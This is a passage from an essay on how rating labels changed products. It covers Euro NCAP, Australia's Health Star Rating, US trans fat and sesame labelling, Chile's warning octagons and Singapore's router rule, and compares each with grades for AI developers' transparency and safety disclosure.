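In the year it raises the standard, a rater could score every company on both the old and new questions. Suppose a developer scored 60 last year, and this year scores 63 on the old questions and 48 on the new ones. It has improved by three points on the old questions, and switching to the new ones lowers its score by 15. A reader who saw only the 48 for this year would think the developer had become 12 points less transparent.

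For thirteen companies and 100 indicators, this would mean another 1,300 decisions. Keeping a fixed core of perhaps 30 questions and replacing the rest as needed would take less work. The nine indicators that remained unchanged in 2025 are too few to serve as that core, because one different answer moves a nine-question score by 11 percentage points.

Tightening the standard is also riskier for AI raters than for Euro NCAP. AI raters can grade a company without its consent, but they see only what it publishes or volunteers. A developer that finds the new questionnaire too demanding can stop filling it in, which leaves the rater with less to score. Fewer developers took part in the transparency index when the questions changed, although no company is known to have declined because of them. Publishing the next edition's questions a year or two ahead would give developers time to collect the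 figures and put little burden on the rater.

### Voluntary stars on food

Since 2014, food companies in Australia and New Zealand have been able to print a Health Star Rating of half a star to five stars on their packets. A formula subtracts points for energy, saturated fat, sugar and sodium, and adds points for protein, fibre, fruit, vegetables, nuts and legumes. Companies calculate the ratings themselves and decide for each product whether to show them.

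Companies mostly display their good ratings. The George Institute's *Lopsided labelling* examined 21,197 products on sale in 2023. Of those that qualified for five stars, 61 percent displayed the rating, compared with 16 percent of those that qualified for half a star. The researchers concluded that companies were using the stars mainly for marketing.

Unraveling has not happened after more than a decade. If it had, shoppers would treat a missing rating as a bad sign, and a company with a three-star cereal would print its stars to avoid suspicion. One reason may be that 39 percent of five-star products don't display their rating, so a shopper who sees no stars can't safely conclude that the food is unhealthy.

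In 2020 ministers set targets for the share of eligible products that should carry the stars, ending with 70 percent by November 2025. They said they would consider making the label compulsory if companies missed the final target. This threat had little effect. Health Star Rating (2026), the scheme's official report, found the stars on 39 percent of eligible products in Australia and 36 percent in New Zealand, up from 35 and 33 percent a year earlier. A company that expected labels to become compulsory anyway had little reason to label its worst products early, and no company could have met the industry-wide target alone.

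In February 2026, the Food Ministers' Meeting (2026) decided by a majority to ask the food regulator, Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ), for a proposal to make the rating compulsory. In May, FSANZ agreed in its *Call for submissions* (2026) that a mandate "appears warranted". The stars are still voluntary, and a second consultation runs until 23 December 2026. FSANZ's *P1067 Health Star Rating System* proposes a transition of at least three years, plus two more for selling old stock. If ministers approved the change in 2027, some packets without stars could remain on sale until 2032, 18 years after the scheme began.

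Making the label compulsory would be fairly cheap. FSANZ's *Preliminary consideration of costs and benefits* (2026) estimates that about 70 percent of packaged food could need a new label. To cover the cost of changing the labels, health spending related to excess weight would have to fall by 0.03 to 0.06 percent over ten years. That is a small reduction, but the estimate is not evidence that it would happen.

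Australia and New Zealand also have to decide whether to raise the standard before or after they make it compulsory. The George Institute (2026) notes that the formula was last reviewed in 2019 and wants another review, but it supports making the stars compulsory first because a review would delay the law further. The regulator takes the same position and wants to wait for new dietary guidelines, according to Food Processing's *Mandatory Health Star Rating revised for a second consultation*. The drawback is that some companies may have to relabel their products twice.

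A law won't fix every problem with the star rating. Many shoppers don't know that it is meant for comparing similar foods, such as two yoghurts. Food Processing's *Food Ministers' Meeting in December* (2026) reports that ministers are planning a campaign from February to May 2027 to explain this. Readers could misuse AI grades in a similar way by comparing a company that only makes images with one that sells a general-purpose chatbot.

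### Did the stars change the food?

Food companies often change their recipes, so a count of labelled products that improved is weak evidence that the label caused the improvement. In one Australian sample of children's foods, every labelled product had a different recipe by 2016, but so did 61 percent of the unlabelled ones, according to the review *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*.

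Bablani, Ni Mhurchu and colleagues dealt with this in *The impact of voluntary front-of-pack nutrition labelling on packaged food reformulation* (2020) by following 58,905 products in Auckland and Sydney supermarkets for up to seven years. As Liang and colleagues did with model cards, they compared each product before and after labelling and subtracted the change in products that never carried the stars.

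| Change after labelling, relative to unlabelled products | New Zealand | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium | −4.0% | −1.4% |
| Sugar | −2.3% | −1.1% (not statistically significant) |
| Saturated fat and protein | No evidence of change | No evidence of change |

These improvements are small, but they were larger among foods that started out unhealthy, which are the least likely to carry the stars. Bablani and colleagues infer that a compulsory label has the most potential to improve diets. This is plausible, but they also point out that companies decide on the recipe and the label together. A company that already planned to cut the salt in its soup had a good reason to add the stars at the same time. Companies forced by law to display half a star may respond less.

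### Trans fat and Chile's black octagons

Compulsory food labels have preceded much larger changes. From January 2006, the United States required companies to list on the nutrition panel how much trans fat a food contained. Trans fat comes mostly from partially hydrogenated oil and raises the risk of heart disease. The FDA estimated that average consumption fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to 1.3 grams by about 2010. Government researchers found that trans fat levels in the blood of white American adults were 58 percent lower in 2009 than in 2000.

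The blood tests show that people ate less trans fat, which a survey of labels could not. But neither figure isolates the effect of the label, because in the same years campaigners sued food companies, the press covered the danger widely, and New York City banned trans fat from its restaurants. A Canadian study cited by Bablani and colleagues has the same weakness. It found that 13 of 18 margarines contained less trans fat after labelling became compulsory, but it had no unlabelled margarines for comparison. A 2019 review by Siyi Shangguan and others estimated, from only a few studies, that labelling reduced the trans fat in foods by 64 percent on average.

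The American rule also had a loophole that let a company print "0 g" if a serving contained less than half a gram of trans fat. A company could therefore qualify by removing most of the trans fat or by making the serving smaller. The FDA later went beyond disclosure and withdrew its approval of partially hydrogenated oils, effective in 2018 for most uses.

Chile provides better evidence that a label caused the change. Since June 2016, packaged foods there have had to carry a black octagon for each limit they exceed on calories, sugar, saturated fat or sodium. Marcela Reyes and colleagues found that the share of products over at least one limit fell from 51 to 44 percent in the first year. On its own, this before-and-after comparison can't rule out a trend that had already begun. The law also restricted advertising to children and sales in schools.

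In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (2023), Nano Barahona, Cristóbal Otero and Sebastián Otero found that many products ended up just below the thresholds for a warning label. This helps to separate the law's effect from other causes. A general fashion for healthier food would spread products more smoothly, because it gives a cereal maker no reason to stop cutting sugar exactly where the warning label disappears.

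San Diego's restaurant scores also bunched at a boundary, and inspectors' leniency may have been the cause. Companies can't reach the cereal threshold that way, because a laboratory can measure the sugar. But the bunching still shows the limits of a single threshold, since a company gets the full benefit as soon as it reaches the threshold and has no further reward for removing more sugar.

Chile dealt with this partly by scheduling tighter limits in advance. The sugar limit for solid food began at 22.5 grams per 100 grams, then fell to 15 grams in 2018 and 10 grams in 2019. Companies could not delay the later limits by holding back improvements in 2016, so raising the standard did not discourage early improvement.

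### Why bakers added sesame

A compulsory label can also make products worse. In 2021 the US Congress added sesame to the allergens that food labels must declare, starting in January 2023. Lawmakers wanted to help people with sesame allergies find food they could eat.

Sesame seeds are small and spread easily through a bakery. A company that made both sesame buns and plain ones had to keep traces of sesame out of the plain ones, which meant expensive cleaning or separate production lines. It could not avoid that work just by printing a warning that the buns might contain sesame, but it could by adding a little sesame flour to the plain buns and listing it as an ingredient. Several bakeries did so, and buns or breadsticks at chains including Wendy's, Chick-fil-A and Olive Garden began to contain sesame.

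The labels were accurate, but people with allergies had fewer foods they could eat. The FDA said it did not support the practice but that the law allowed it. Other companies listed sesame in products that had none, and in 2024 the agency warned Bimbo Bakeries for doing so.

A similar rule for AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a law required developers either to show that a model's training data contained no personal information or to declare that it might. Because cleaning the data is expensive and a declaration is free, a developer that had been removing personal information could stop doing so and make the declaration instead.

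### Singapore's router rule

Singapore combines a compulsory minimum with voluntary higher grades. Its Cyber Security Agency introduced a label for internet-connected devices in October 2020, with four levels:

| Level | What the device needs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protections, such as no shared default password and a supply of security updates | The developer declares it |
| 2 | Security as part of the design process | The developer declares it |
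| 3 | No common software weaknesses | An approved laboratory tests it |
| 4 | Resistance to simple attacks | An approved laboratory tries to break in |

Makers of cameras, locks and most other devices can choose whether to apply, but home Wi-Fi routers sold in Singapore have had to meet at least level 1 since 2021. A router connects every other device in the home, so a weak one can expose them all.

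The compulsory requirements are easy to meet, and the developer only has to declare that its product meets them. This keeps the law cheap to apply, but the more demanding tests are voluntary, so the products that most need a laboratory test may never get one. The rule has probably removed the most basic faults, such as a password shared by every unit, because anyone with a router can check for them. It is unknown whether attackers now break into fewer Singaporean routers.

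A legislature could divide AI disclosure in the same way. It could require every large developer to publish a short list of facts and leave raters to identify the developers that disclose more. California's SB 53 already sets part of such a minimum, but it does not include a grade.

### What went with real product change

The cases differ in how visible the label is, whether companies can avoid it and who does the testing.

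| Label | Where buyers see it | Can a company avoid it? | Who tests | What happened to products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy label | In shops and online | No | Manufacturers, with official spot checks | Much more efficient, mostly because of minimum standards |
| Euro NCAP | In advertising and reviews | No, because the testers can buy the car | Euro NCAP | Safer, with crash rules tightening too |
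| Health Star Rating | On about four in ten eligible packets | Yes | Manufacturers calculate it | Slightly less sodium and sugar |
| US trans fat | On the nutrition panel | No | Manufacturers, with few official checks | Much less trans fat, with lawsuits and local bans as other causes |
| Chilean warnings | On the front of the packet | Only by changing the recipe | Manufacturers, with official inspections | Fewer products over the limits |
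| US sesame | In the ingredients or allergen statement | No | Manufacturers | Some companies added sesame |
| Singapore's cybersecurity label | On the device or its packaging | Yes, except for routers | Developers at levels 1 and 2, laboratories at 3 and 4 | Unknown |

Seven labels are too few to show which feature matters most, especially since the compulsory ones often came with other rules, but some explanations fit better than others. The label that companies could leave off had the smallest measured effect. Euro NCAP cannot make anyone display its stars, but it tests cars whether or not the manufacturer agrees, which has much the same result as making the label compulsory. Routine independent testing was not essential for trans fat or the Chilean warnings, because a suspicious rival or official could send a packet to a laboratory.

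The sesame law required a visible label, but it failed because adding sesame was cheaper than keeping it out. For a label to work, a company must also be able to improve what buyers care about at a reasonable cost, as a biscuit maker can by changing its oil or a car maker can by strengthening a door.

AI labels have few of these features:

- **Visible to buyers.** None of the main grades appears where people choose a chatbot. The closest is the badge that White and colleagues offer for a model's web page, which people may see before they download the model.
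- **Compulsory.** No law requires a developer to display a grade. Laws in Europe and California compel some disclosure without grading it, and Shen and colleagues doubt that regulators can check most of what those laws require about training data.
- **Independently tested.** Anyone can confirm that a developer has released a model's weights. The *AI Safety Index* also draws on some benchmark results. For most other claims, the raters of disclosure have only the developer's word.
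- **Tied to an outcome the maker controls.** All the disclosure grades meet this condition in a narrow sense, because a developer can publish a document whenever it likes. But the document is not the outcome that most readers care about. A developer can describe its safeguards this week, while making them work may take years.

The openness grades most resemble the successful product labels because users can check the main claim and developers can improve their results, but the grades don't measure safety.
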